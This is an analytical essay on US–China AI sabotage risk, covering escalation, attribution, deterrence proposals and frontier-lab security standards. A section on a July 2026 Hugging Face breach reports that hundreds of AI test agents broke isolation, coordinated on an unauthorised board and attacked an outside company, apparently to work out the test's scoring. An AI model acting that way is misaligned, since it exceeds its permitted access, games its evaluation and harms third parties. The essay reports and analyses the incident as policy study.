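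蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) cites William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, who objected to the idea of bombing Chinese AI data centres. He called it extremely reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers over what a data centre might be used for.

### How a limited attack grows

Suppose China secretly gains access to an American lab's training systems only to learn how fast the lab is progressing, and the lab discovers the intrusion. The access needed to read a training run is often enough to alter it, so the lab can't tell from the access alone whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. In his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan argues that this ambiguity makes even defensive spying look threatening. Groups such as Volt Typhoon, which American agencies accuse of preparing to disrupt infrastructure,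 give officials a reason to assume sabotage.

Discovery also puts pressure on the intruder, which might immediately carry out sabotage it had kept in reserve if it expected to lose its access the next day.

The victim's government then has to judge what the attacker intended. The theft of a file could be an attempt to catch up, or the first step in the sequence Harris and Harris describe, where China copies what it needs and then cripples the lab. A failed training run could be a warning, an attempt to gain six months, or an accident. Officials may leave the lab exposed to another attack if they underestimate the threat, or retaliate for something the other side did not do if they overestimate it.

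Retaliation in kind may not seem proportionate to the side that suffers it, because the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If China disabled 5% of American compute and the United States responded by disabling an equal amount of Chinese compute, China would lose more than a third of its total. If the United States instead disabled 5% of China's compute, American hawks could complain that China had lost only a seventh as much.

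States can also retaliate against a different target. After Stuxnet, hackers working for Iran flooded American banks' websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013, according to a later US indictment. The response stayed in cyberspace and did not lead to war, as with most cyberattacks between states. This is a good reason to doubt that one attack on a lab would automatically lead to a second.

A series of attacks is more dangerous than a single one, even if both governments correctly judge each step to be fairly safe. If each exchange has a 10% chance of leading to something worse, five exchanges have about a 41% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.9⁵).

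Time pressure could be the biggest difference between an AI crisis and earlier cyber disputes. A government that thinks its rival is years from superintelligence has time to investigate, protest and impose sanctions. If it expects the rival to succeed in three months, it may see a four-month investigation as surrender. It could also take better-defended data centres or a missed inspection as signs of the rival's last preparations. The rival, knowing this, might hurry to finish before an attack comes, and each government's haste would confirm the other's fears.

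The same fear could draw in other countries. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their best models.

### A fictional example

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, depicts several of these steps. It is fiction meant to make a forecast concrete.

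In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has built Agent-2, a model that greatly speeds up AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its weights. OpenBrain's monitoring detects the transfer, and the American government soon concludes that China was responsible. In response, the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese lab. The attacks do little serious damage, because China has already moved much of its computing power to a protected site and isolated it from outside networks. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

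As American AI pulls further ahead, officials in Washington consider how they could physically attack Chinese data centres if they had to. Some people in Beijing consider blockading or invading Taiwan. The story has two endings, and the United States and China do not fight a major war in either. In one, AI systems that nobody controls arrange a false peace and later kill nearly everyone. In the other, the American government slows down, makes its AI more trustworthy and reaches a deal with China.

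The United States first responds to the theft with sabotage, so the conflict moves from stealing to causing damage almost at once. This is plausible, but it depends on two convenient details: OpenBrain discovers the theft quickly, and Washington is confident about who did it. The president would have had nothing to retaliate for if OpenBrain had not yet noticed the theft, and he might have waited or attacked the wrong country if he had been unsure who was responsible.

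### Finding out who did it

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. Investigators compare the intruder's tools and methods with earlier cases, trace the computers used in the attack, and may draw on informants or intercepted messages. They must also decide whether the attackers were following a government's orders, which technical evidence alone may not show.

American governments have often taken months to name a culprit publicly.

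| Attack | When it became known | When Washington publicly blamed a state | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 2014 | December 2014 (North Korea) | 25 days |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | December 2017 (North Korea) | 7 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018 (Russia) | Nearly 8 months |
| SolarWinds | December 2020 | April 2021 (Russia) | 4 months |

Officials usually know more than they announce, and American agencies had already said in January 2021 that the SolarWinds hackers were probably Russian. The agencies would also work faster in a crisis. But officials' private confidence would not be enough if the president needed to persuade allies, Congress or the other government.

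Early guesses about who carried out an attack can be badly wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, somebody broke into a series of American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had been advising them.

An attacker can also plant misleading evidence. The malicious code that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained clues pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A third country could do the same when attacking an AI lab. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it can't compete in AI by other means, and it might be happy for the United States to blame China.

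The value of a clue depends on how easily someone else could have left it. Suppose officials begin with a 70% belief that China attacked a lab, then find a tool that appears in 60% of Chinese operations and 20% of attacks by anyone else. Their confidence should rise to 87.5% (0.42 ÷ 0.48), so retaliating against China would still carry a one-in-eight chance of punishing the wrong party. If other attackers have learned to use the tool to frame China, and it now appears in 60% of their attacks too, finding it should leave the officials' confidence at 70%.

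### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI company suffered a large attack with no state behind it. Intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, whose hacking abilities it had been testing.

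METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its account in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

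It took nine days from the start of the attack to find the probable culprit, which is fast compared with most of the cases in the table. But OpenAI could search its own records and had no wish to fight Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese lab, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American company's claim that its agents had escaped from a test, and a company secretly helping American intelligence could make the same claim.

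The incident also makes large scale, one of the usual signs of a state operation, less reliable. Investigators who saw 700 coordinated intruders would once have had good reason to suspect a government, but now they may also have to consider a software test that went wrong, perhaps at a lab in their own country.

A government that wanted to avoid a war over an accident could use this uncertainty as a reason, or an excuse, to wait. The more often AI agents attack companies without orders, the more easily a state can pass off an intentional attack as another accident.

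### What people do in exercises

Nobody has observed a crisis over sabotage of a frontier lab, so researchers use role-playing exercises. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants attend a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser, where they diagnose a crisis, discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action to the president.

RAND ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. Participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion trying to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, they received news about a leading American AI company. Participants who believed that whoever got AGI first would gain a lasting advantage argued for a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about the benefits of getting AGI first drive the risk of attack.

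Other games suggest that rivalry is hard to stop, but that cyberattacks need not lead to military force. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. The game's facilitators repeatedly saw players race each other, and stress how much a good outcome depended on cooperation. Schneider studied games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 and found players reluctant to respond to cyberattacks with military escalation. Those games were not about AGI, so the players had less reason to fear that waiting would be fatal.

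Six runs are too few to estimate how often real leaders would make a particular choice. Even if all six groups had made the same choice, and were a random sample of possible leaders, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 60%. The groups were not a random sample, because researchers choose the participants. Researchers also decide what intelligence participants receive and often what options they have, and participants who recommend a strike do not face its consequences.

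Two Moonshots also casts every player as an adviser to the American president, so it can't show how Chinese leaders would respond. Games like this are better for finding problems than for estimating probabilities. If former officials in several groups all ask who attacked and nobody can say, a government learns something useful about what it needs to prepare.

### The case for threatening sabotage

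Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will want to sabotage each other's superintelligence projects whether or not anyone recommends it, because poor information, sudden breakthroughs and fear of a rival's dominance are inherent in the race. They say MAIM would make this situation less dangerous by having governments state what would provoke them, start with mild measures and open their projects to inspection.

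The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that threatening to sabotage a rival's work is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the rival's bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage is self-defence. The attacker may see it that way, but the state whose lab was attacked would probably call its retaliation self-defence too, so this argument does little to prevent escalation.

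Hendrycks and Khoja also distinguish MAIM, which works by disrupting a project before it succeeds, from nuclear deterrence, which works by threatening retaliation. In September 2025 they compared MAIM with American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less encouraging now, because five months later the United States and Israel began a much larger war with Iran.

### Would the threat stop anyone?

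Rehman and colleagues doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would work. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or continues and suffers a successful attack, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also thinks an attack would not do enough damage to deter a dedicated rival.

The argument is easier to assess with numbers. Let V be the value of success, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, I the money and effort still needed, and C any further penalty that comes with the attack. Compared with stopping, which costs and gains nothing, it makes sense to continue when

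(1 − s) × V > I + s × C.

Take a project worth 100 if it succeeds, which still needs an investment of 10.

| Situation | Expected value of success | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage works 80% of the time | 20 | 10 | Continue |
| Sabotage works 95% of the time | 5 | 10 | Stop |
| Sabotage works 80% of the time, with a further penalty of 20 | 20 | 26 | Stop |
| Sabotage works 95% of the time, but only 2 remains to be invested | 5 | 2 | Continue |

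Rehman and colleagues' objection holds in the first row but not the second, because a state that expects to fail can save its money. The last row is more worrying because money already spent doesn't affect the decision. The threat therefore weakens as the project nears completion, which is when the rival most wants the threat to work. The rival could restore its effect by threatening a harsher penalty, but that would be an escalation.

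The inequality also assumes that stopping is safe. If a state expects its rival to carry on, stopping could itself be disastrous, and only a much stronger threat would persuade the state to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend resources on protecting its project, which would slow its research. It might also choose safer methods if its rivals reserved their strongest threats for the most dangerous methods. And by refusing every demand for talks or inspection, it would give others good evidence of its intentions. This last benefit is doubtful, because a state might protect its labs out of fear of sabotage, and a policy of threatening sabotage would make such defensive measures look more like aggression.

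### Red lines that are hard to see

A red line is a limit that a state warns others not to cross. The main red line for MAIM is "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted work. They argue that disruption would clearly be warranted once a large number of AI systems are designing their successors without people.

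A red line at full automation is clearer than one at "AGI", which they agree would be too vague. But a lab could approach full automation gradually, and much of the danger would come near the end. Suppose AI does its part of the research almost instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research would then go twice as fast with 50% of the work automated, ten times as fast with 90%, and a hundred times as fast with 99%. A foreign intelligence service would have to distinguish 90% from 99%, although the lab might look much the same from outside. Real labs would speed up less than this, since experiments also take time and chips.

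Abecassis raises a related objection that rivals would notice too late if recursion produced superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line with a wider margin of safety. This is a reasonable answer if the inspections exist by then. Without them, governments would have to rely on spies, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that poor visibility could lead them to miss sudden progress or panic over false signs of it. Rehman and colleagues likewise warn about attacks based on bad intelligence.

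Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford question whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. They and Abecassis also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could quickly turn a short lead into a long one, and that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. Agencies do prepare such attacks, but it would be harder to get a president to order one against a nuclear power because of a forecast about software.

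Hendrycks and Khoja think critics demand too much precision. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies. Vague threats can clearly deter. But everyone would recognise a national blackout, while the two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a lab had begun recursion.

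### Secret sabotage and clear signals

Wildeford and Delaney point out that an attack on an AI project may be hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the project has failed no matter who caused the failure. In the same essay, they also say that early, limited attacks can signal that a state has crossed a line.

An act of sabotage can't easily be both deniable and a warning. If a lab can't tell whether China, Russia or a faulty cooling system stopped its training run, it doesn't know whose red line it crossed, or whether there was one. As with a planted backdoor, the attacker can send a warning only by revealing itself, which invites retaliation.

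A state could warn its rival beforehand that it would disrupt any project beyond a certain stage. The rival might then recognize an unexplained failure at that stage as sabotage, but it might also blame the state for an accidental failure. After the Hugging Face attack, a lab would also have to consider whether somebody else's runaway agents had caused the failure.

The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than the one Hendrycks and Khoja make. The possibility of sabotage could make leaders more cautious and more willing to accept inspections, but actual sabotage would often create the confusion that inspections are meant to prevent. Threats seem most likely to make the rivalry more stable if both governments have agreed on what to forbid and can check compliance, and such an agreement would already have removed part of the danger.

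### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr instead proposes mutual restraint, in which each government would avoid a bid for dominance if the other did the same. This addresses the fear behind an attack more directly than a threat does. But it still faces the commitment problem that Fearon described, so it needs inspections nearly as much as MAIM does. If the inspections are imperfect, mutual restraint has the advantage that a state that sees an ambiguous sign can ask for an explanation without having already threatened to attack.

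David Frelinger and Karl Mueller favour resilience. RAND has made a broader case for resilience as a source of national advantage, comparing it with civil defence and the preparations against terrorism after 11 September 2001. It sees a role for companies and for local and national governments, and puts more emphasis on how people use AI than on how labs develop it. A country that could keep its electricity, hospitals and government running through an AI-assisted attack would have less reason to panic about a rival's new model, and could wait for better evidence before retaliating.

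Resilience is easier to begin than an agreement because it doesn't require the rival's consent. But it would take years to build, and it would do little to reassure leaders who expect superintelligence to overcome any defence. It is most useful if AI changes the balance of power gradually.

### The incident channel

Washington and Beijing have taken a small step towards handling a crisis together. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up further talks. The first formal dialogue on AI safety was due in mid-September, with AI-directed cyberattacks among the topics, according to a Reuters report cited by 蕃新聞. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, had already argued that the two governments should put AI safety on the agenda of any high-level meeting, because instability that AI causes in one country can quickly spread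 to others.

After Trump and Xi met again in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 25 September). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. On 19 October, Washington sanctioned the companies linked to Linwei Ding, and Beijing promised countermeasures.

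The channel could be very useful in a case like Hugging Face. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese lab during a test, Washington could tell Beijing before Chinese investigators reached their own conclusion. Beijing would be more likely to believe the warning if it came with records that Chinese engineers could check, but those records might reveal how the American lab trains and tests its models. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on what each would hand over and how soon.

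Earlier channels between the two countries have a mixed record. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would respond to each other's requests for help with cyberattacks and would set up a hotline for disputes. The agreement also banned stealing commercial secrets, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that ban. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents would have to work in a similar crisis, when a government may be reluctant to take a call.

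## Why lab security is treated as a national-security question

Preventing an attack would be better than relying on a hotline, which helps only after something has gone wrong and only if someone answers. But private companies have to do most of the work of prevention. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that American security agencies rely on AI infrastructure they don't own and on a technology they can't replicate.

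### What a company's own interests leave out

A lab that decides on purely commercial grounds will probably spend less on security than the public would want. Suppose better protection costs $300 million and lowers the chance of a theft by ten percentage points, and that a theft would cost the lab $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion. The protection would save the lab only $100 million on average, so the lab doesn't buy it, even though it would save the lab and the public together $1.1 billion. These figures are illustrative, but after a real theft the lab would still have its own copy of the model, while most victims of the stolen copy's misuse would have no connection to the lab.

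Code-breaking is one example. The National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that discoveries by frontier AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, are a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects important information. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that thieves might steal any new code-breaking methods from the labs. The NSA and two other government bodies said recent advances in AI were not an immediate and widespread threat. But if someone stole a working method, banks, hospitals and governments would bear the losses.

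A company also knows less than a government about who is trying to get in. An intelligence agency might learn from an intercepted message that a foreign service is targeting a lab, while the lab knows only about the attempts it detects. A lab can't inspect everything it buys, either. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, reports that the security firm Wiz discovered a flaw in 2025 that could have let attackers steal model weights or manipulate outputs on an Nvidia server. There is no evidence that anyone exploited it.

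Government help doesn't guarantee safety, though. The hackers behind the 2017 WannaCry attack used an exploit that the NSA had developed and then lost control of.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights groups attackers into five categories by capability and matches each category with a security level (SL) meant to stop it. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

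| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
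| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

If each layer of security independently stopped half of all attempts, two layers would let 25% through, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. Real layers are rarely so independent, because one corrupt administrator may have access to several.

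SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. SL3 does, mainly by giving fewer people access and hardening the software they use to work with the weights. Moving to SL4 is more disruptive because the lab can no longer trust ordinary hardware or software at critical points, so it may have to change how it sets up its data centres. It also has to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals.

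In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be impossible for the time being, because it did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard methods. This is a problem for labs, whose customers need the model to be online. RAND recommends developing specialised devices that would hold the weights securely while still letting the model work. It also expects labs to need help from the national-security community. Agencies could vet personnel, share what they know about foreign services' methods, and contribute their long experience of protecting material to the top-secret standard that SL5 requires.

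Work would be slower at SL5. Nobody could be alone with the most sensitive systems, and an engineer might not be allowed to connect an outside device even to fix a serious fault in a live service. Some of the changes could take years.

RAND's experts largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the model weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. SL5 is therefore an informed guess about what would be enough to stop such an operation.

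Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out a parallel scale for algorithmic insights. At its third level, labs divide research into formal compartments and stop employees from using their own devices for AI research. At the fourth, they add radio-shielded rooms, restrict international travel, and require staff to report relationships. Employees must also take holidays, partly so that irregularities come to light while they are away. Labs would have to give up AI coding assistants that run on outside computers, which would be hard for companies whose engineers depend on them.

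A recent arrest shows why physical searches matter for protecting research ideas. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that American prosecutors and company officials said in October that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI, had been arrested on allegations of hiding a sophisticated recording device in one of the company's offices. OpenAI often used the room for highly confidential meetings. A microphone there could pick up product plans or a research idea, though it couldn't steal a model's weights.

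### Where the labs stand

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports a general belief that AI companies are at security levels 2 to 3. It says that reaching level 4 or 5 would be a substantial challenge that a few months of quick fixes could not meet. That rating is a summary of opinion from 2025, not a measurement, and labs may have improved since.

Companies' own documents mostly describe the security they are aiming for, which they may not have reached. Anthropic's May 2025 standard did not require the company to withstand a state that specifically targeted it, so the standard was closer to SL3 than SL4. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers directly to RAND's levels. Its February 2025 version recommended stronger security for models that could automate AI research than for models that could help hackers.

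Outsiders can read these policies and sometimes see evidence of failure, such as a leak or an arrest, but they can't easily confirm that a lab is secure. A lab with no known breach may have excellent security, or it may have failed to detect an intruder. Publishing every detail of the defences would help attackers, so it would be better for an independent auditor to test them and publish only the level reached. Such an audit would be weaker evidence at SL4 and SL5, because few auditors could imitate a leading intelligence service.

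### What governments require and what they merely request

American policy on lab security relies heavily on cooperation. European and Chinese law place more general duties on companies.

| Measure | Binding on labs? | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | No | Early government access to models with advanced cyber abilities |
| US security memorandum, 5 June 2026 | Only through government contracts | Help for willing companies, and security rules for agencies |
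| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | No | Internal controls and an external auditor |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publishing how the lab protects unreleased weights |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Adequate protection for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure |
| China's Counter-Espionage Law | Yes | Precautions against spying, with broad state powers to investigate |

Trump's June executive order invites companies to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days and that many companies preferred a shorter one. Agencies will use a classified test to decide which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation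 and Risk* notes that the order expressly says it must not be read as authorising mandatory licences or approvals.

Early access helps the government learn which new models might be dangerous, but it doesn't make them harder to steal. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days later, does more to address theft. It gave agencies 120 days to set up partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint exercises, help with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber protection for data centres. They may also include research that companies can't do alone, which SL5 seems to require.

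The memorandum's mandatory parts require government agencies to develop baseline security practices for their own AI, and to use contracts or other means to ensure that neither a supplier nor an adversary can secretly alter or disable a system they depend on. A lab could therefore face strict terms if it sells to the government, but could otherwise ignore them. The clearest enforceable civilian measure to follow the executive order also applies to agencies, and according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, it concerns how they deal with software flaws.

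The September accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). An auditor could be useful if it examined security against foreign states and were free to report a failure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a "Super Intelligence Force" that held its first meeting in October and is meant to build on the accord.

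ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and confirming that it is contained before work resumes. They could help prevent another incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't cover defending a lab against a foreign intelligence service.

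California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Neither law prescribes a RAND security level. From August 2026 the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

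A voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must say which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and non-state groups, and report serious breaches, such as the theft of model weights, within five days. Meta declined to sign but must still obey the Act.

China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover a wider range of documents and data related to national security. The law applies to all organisations, so it protects AI labs without singling them out. Other measures are less formal. Officials have advised leading researchers against visiting the United States, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told state-funded data-centre projects to use only Chinese AI chips. Using Chinese chips gives the United States less opportunity to tamper with the hardware, though it also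 supports Chinese chipmakers. Official advice is closer to an order in China than in the United States, because few Chinese companies would feel free to refuse it.

*America's Endangered AI* argues that Washington should set binding minimum controls for frontier labs, covering weights, training systems and insider access. It also recommends designating AI as a critical-infrastructure sector, with mandatory reporting of cyber incidents. It suggests keeping the people who help after a breach separate from law enforcement, as Singapore does, so that companies aren't afraid to ask for help. That separation might have helped in 2023, when OpenAI did not tell the FBI that a hacker had read its employee forum.

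### The case against treating labs as security sites

The richest companies would find it easiest to meet a requirement to reach SL4 or SL5. Smaller rivals might give up frontier research or sell themselves to a larger lab, leaving fewer companies in control of the technology. Those companies would also depend more on the agencies that supplied their threat intelligence and vetted their staff.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, who worries that the government could use its role in choosing early partners against companies it is in conflict with. The government already has such a conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon labelled a supply-chain risk in 2026. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon did this after the company insisted on keeping restrictions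 against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and a federal court later issued an injunction against the label. The June order gives no criteria for selecting partners, so unfair selection would be hard to show.

Agencies may also want more access to AI models than they need to keep them safe. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of professing support for civil liberties in the June memorandum without meaningfully protecting them. An agency that protects a lab could also become an important customer for the lab's surveillance tools, and the public might know little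 about either relationship.

Secrecy also makes other dangers harder to manage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race encourages labs to hide their research from competitors, although the public needs information to debate AI and hold developers to account. Restricting information to separate teams could also prevent a safety researcher from learning that another team has seen the same worrying behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers at their second level, but employees can't report problems that are hidden from them. Secrecy would also harm science outside the labs. If Google had kept the transformer secret in 2017, many of today's labs might not exist.

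Many people who warn about espionage have something to gain. Agencies can seek money and access, security firms can sell products, and labs can present themselves as too important to regulate. OpenAI has argued that some rules, such as those on copyrighted training material, would hurt America's prospects in the AGI race with China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. After the arrest at OpenAI, Clayton said it underlined why winning the "super intelligence race" was a matter of national security, but a hidden microphone is a stronger reason to search meeting rooms than to build AI faster.

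*America's Endangered AI* cites a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese espionage and intellectual-property theft from 1995 to 2024. It says that American defences failed in every case, but a list of successful thefts can't show how often defences work. The article also links the hacking of the Canadian company Nortel to its bankruptcy, but Nortel had been through an accounting scandal and the collapse of the telecoms boom too.

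The warnings can be true despite these interests. Ding did take Google's files, and American agencies have accused China of getting into critical infrastructure. But governments should ask for better evidence as the measures become more intrusive. SL1 to SL3 would protect a lab against criminals and dishonest employees even if no state attacked it. The case for SL4 and SL5 depends much more on claims about foreign states that the public can't check.

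### How better defences could provoke a worse attack

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different problem, which would exist even if strong security were free. A rival can tolerate another country's progress more easily if it can watch the work, copy some of it or quietly disrupt it. If labs become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival that still wants to stop them can threaten only missile strikes. If projects are hidden, the rival might also fire on a data centre that it wrongly believes is training the most advanced model.

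Suppose a country is deciding whether to attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from building superintelligence. In this illustration, the country would lose 100 if the rival succeeded, 5 by carrying out covert sabotage, and 25 by striking openly, which includes the risk of war. Covert sabotage would reduce the danger from the rival's superintelligence by a fifth if the rival's security is weak, but by only a twentieth if it is strong. An open strike would halve the danger, or reduce it by a third if the rival has dispersed and reinforced its data centres.

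| Security | Danger the rival sees | Loss covert sabotage averts (cost 5) | Loss an open strike averts (cost 25) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 4 | 10 | No attack |
| Weak | 60% | 12 | 30 | Covert sabotage |
| Strong against sabotage only | 60% | 3 | 30 | Open strike |
| Strong, with reinforced sites | 60% | 3 | 20 | No attack |

Strong digital security with exposed buildings is the most dangerous combination here. If the rival puts the danger at 60%, blocking sabotage makes a strike its best remaining option. Protecting the buildings as well makes a strike too ineffective to be worthwhile. A country that improves its digital security much faster than its physical security could therefore pass through a dangerous period.

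The result depends on better security frightening the rival. That is plausible if the rival kept up mainly through theft, but nobody has shown that China does. Chinese companies do a lot of original research, and they can distil models without breaking into a lab. A lab could also improve its security without moving any further ahead.

Iran offers some support for the argument. It built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, where the plant would be harder to sabotage or to destroy with ordinary bombs. In June 2025 the United States attacked the site with its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. The protection didn't prevent an attack, and it may have influenced which weapons the United States used. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and bombing China would be much riskier for the United States.

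Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the milder options are as useful as they seem. States with strong cyber forces have rarely caused severe, targeted damage through hacking, even in wartime. If that is true of AI labs, better security weakens deterrence less than a supporter of MAIM might think. They don't advise leaving labs exposed, and say they can't determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

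Weak lab security makes a lasting lead less likely, because a competitor can steal the latest model, and this might reassure a government that fears being dominated. But it could let criminals or terrorists obtain a model that helps with cyberattacks, and once a stolen model has spread, nobody can take back every copy. Theft can also look like preparation for sabotage, so discovering a spy at a poorly secured lab could still cause a crisis.

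Barnett and Scher's idea of security that stops non-state groups but leaves states able to interfere corresponds roughly to SL3. If labs are at SL2 to SL3, they may already be near that level. Staying there deliberately would be hard, because a lab can't reliably leave itself open to Chinese intelligence while keeping out a criminal who buys the same tools, and AI is making those tools cheaper. Few executives would tell their customers that they had left a security gap for the sake of international stability.

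### Defences that a rival has little reason to fear

Some protections largely avoid this dilemma because the rival benefits from them too. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want a terrorist group to steal a dangerous model, or a third country to plant a backdoor in one. Checking training data, comparing models with approved copies and requiring two people to approve changes all make tampering harder. These measures also block covert sabotage by the rival, but secret tampering is a poor way to send a warning, so blocking it does little to weaken deterrence.

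Containing a lab's own AI agents is even less threatening to China. If containment stops them from breaking into a Chinese company during a test, China is safer and the United States avoids having to explain an accident. Secure, tamper-resistant logs also make it easier to identify an attacker and harder for a third country to frame another country for an attack.

Spare data centres and backup copies give a government more time to investigate an outage, because a single one no longer threatens the whole project. But they also make sabotage less effective, so a rival that relies on the threat of sabotage may see them as preparation for a race. Reinforced buildings have much the same effects, though a secret underground site would alarm a rival more than a visible one with thick walls.

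Keeping states away from weights and research ideas is the hardest defence to reconcile with a rival's fears, because it can both protect a growing lead and hide its size. Governments could protect the weights without hiding the lead by letting inspectors check how much computing power a project uses or how far it has automated its research. The June memorandum moves towards secrecy at home and more spying abroad. It directs American intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI, and China has strong reason to do the same.

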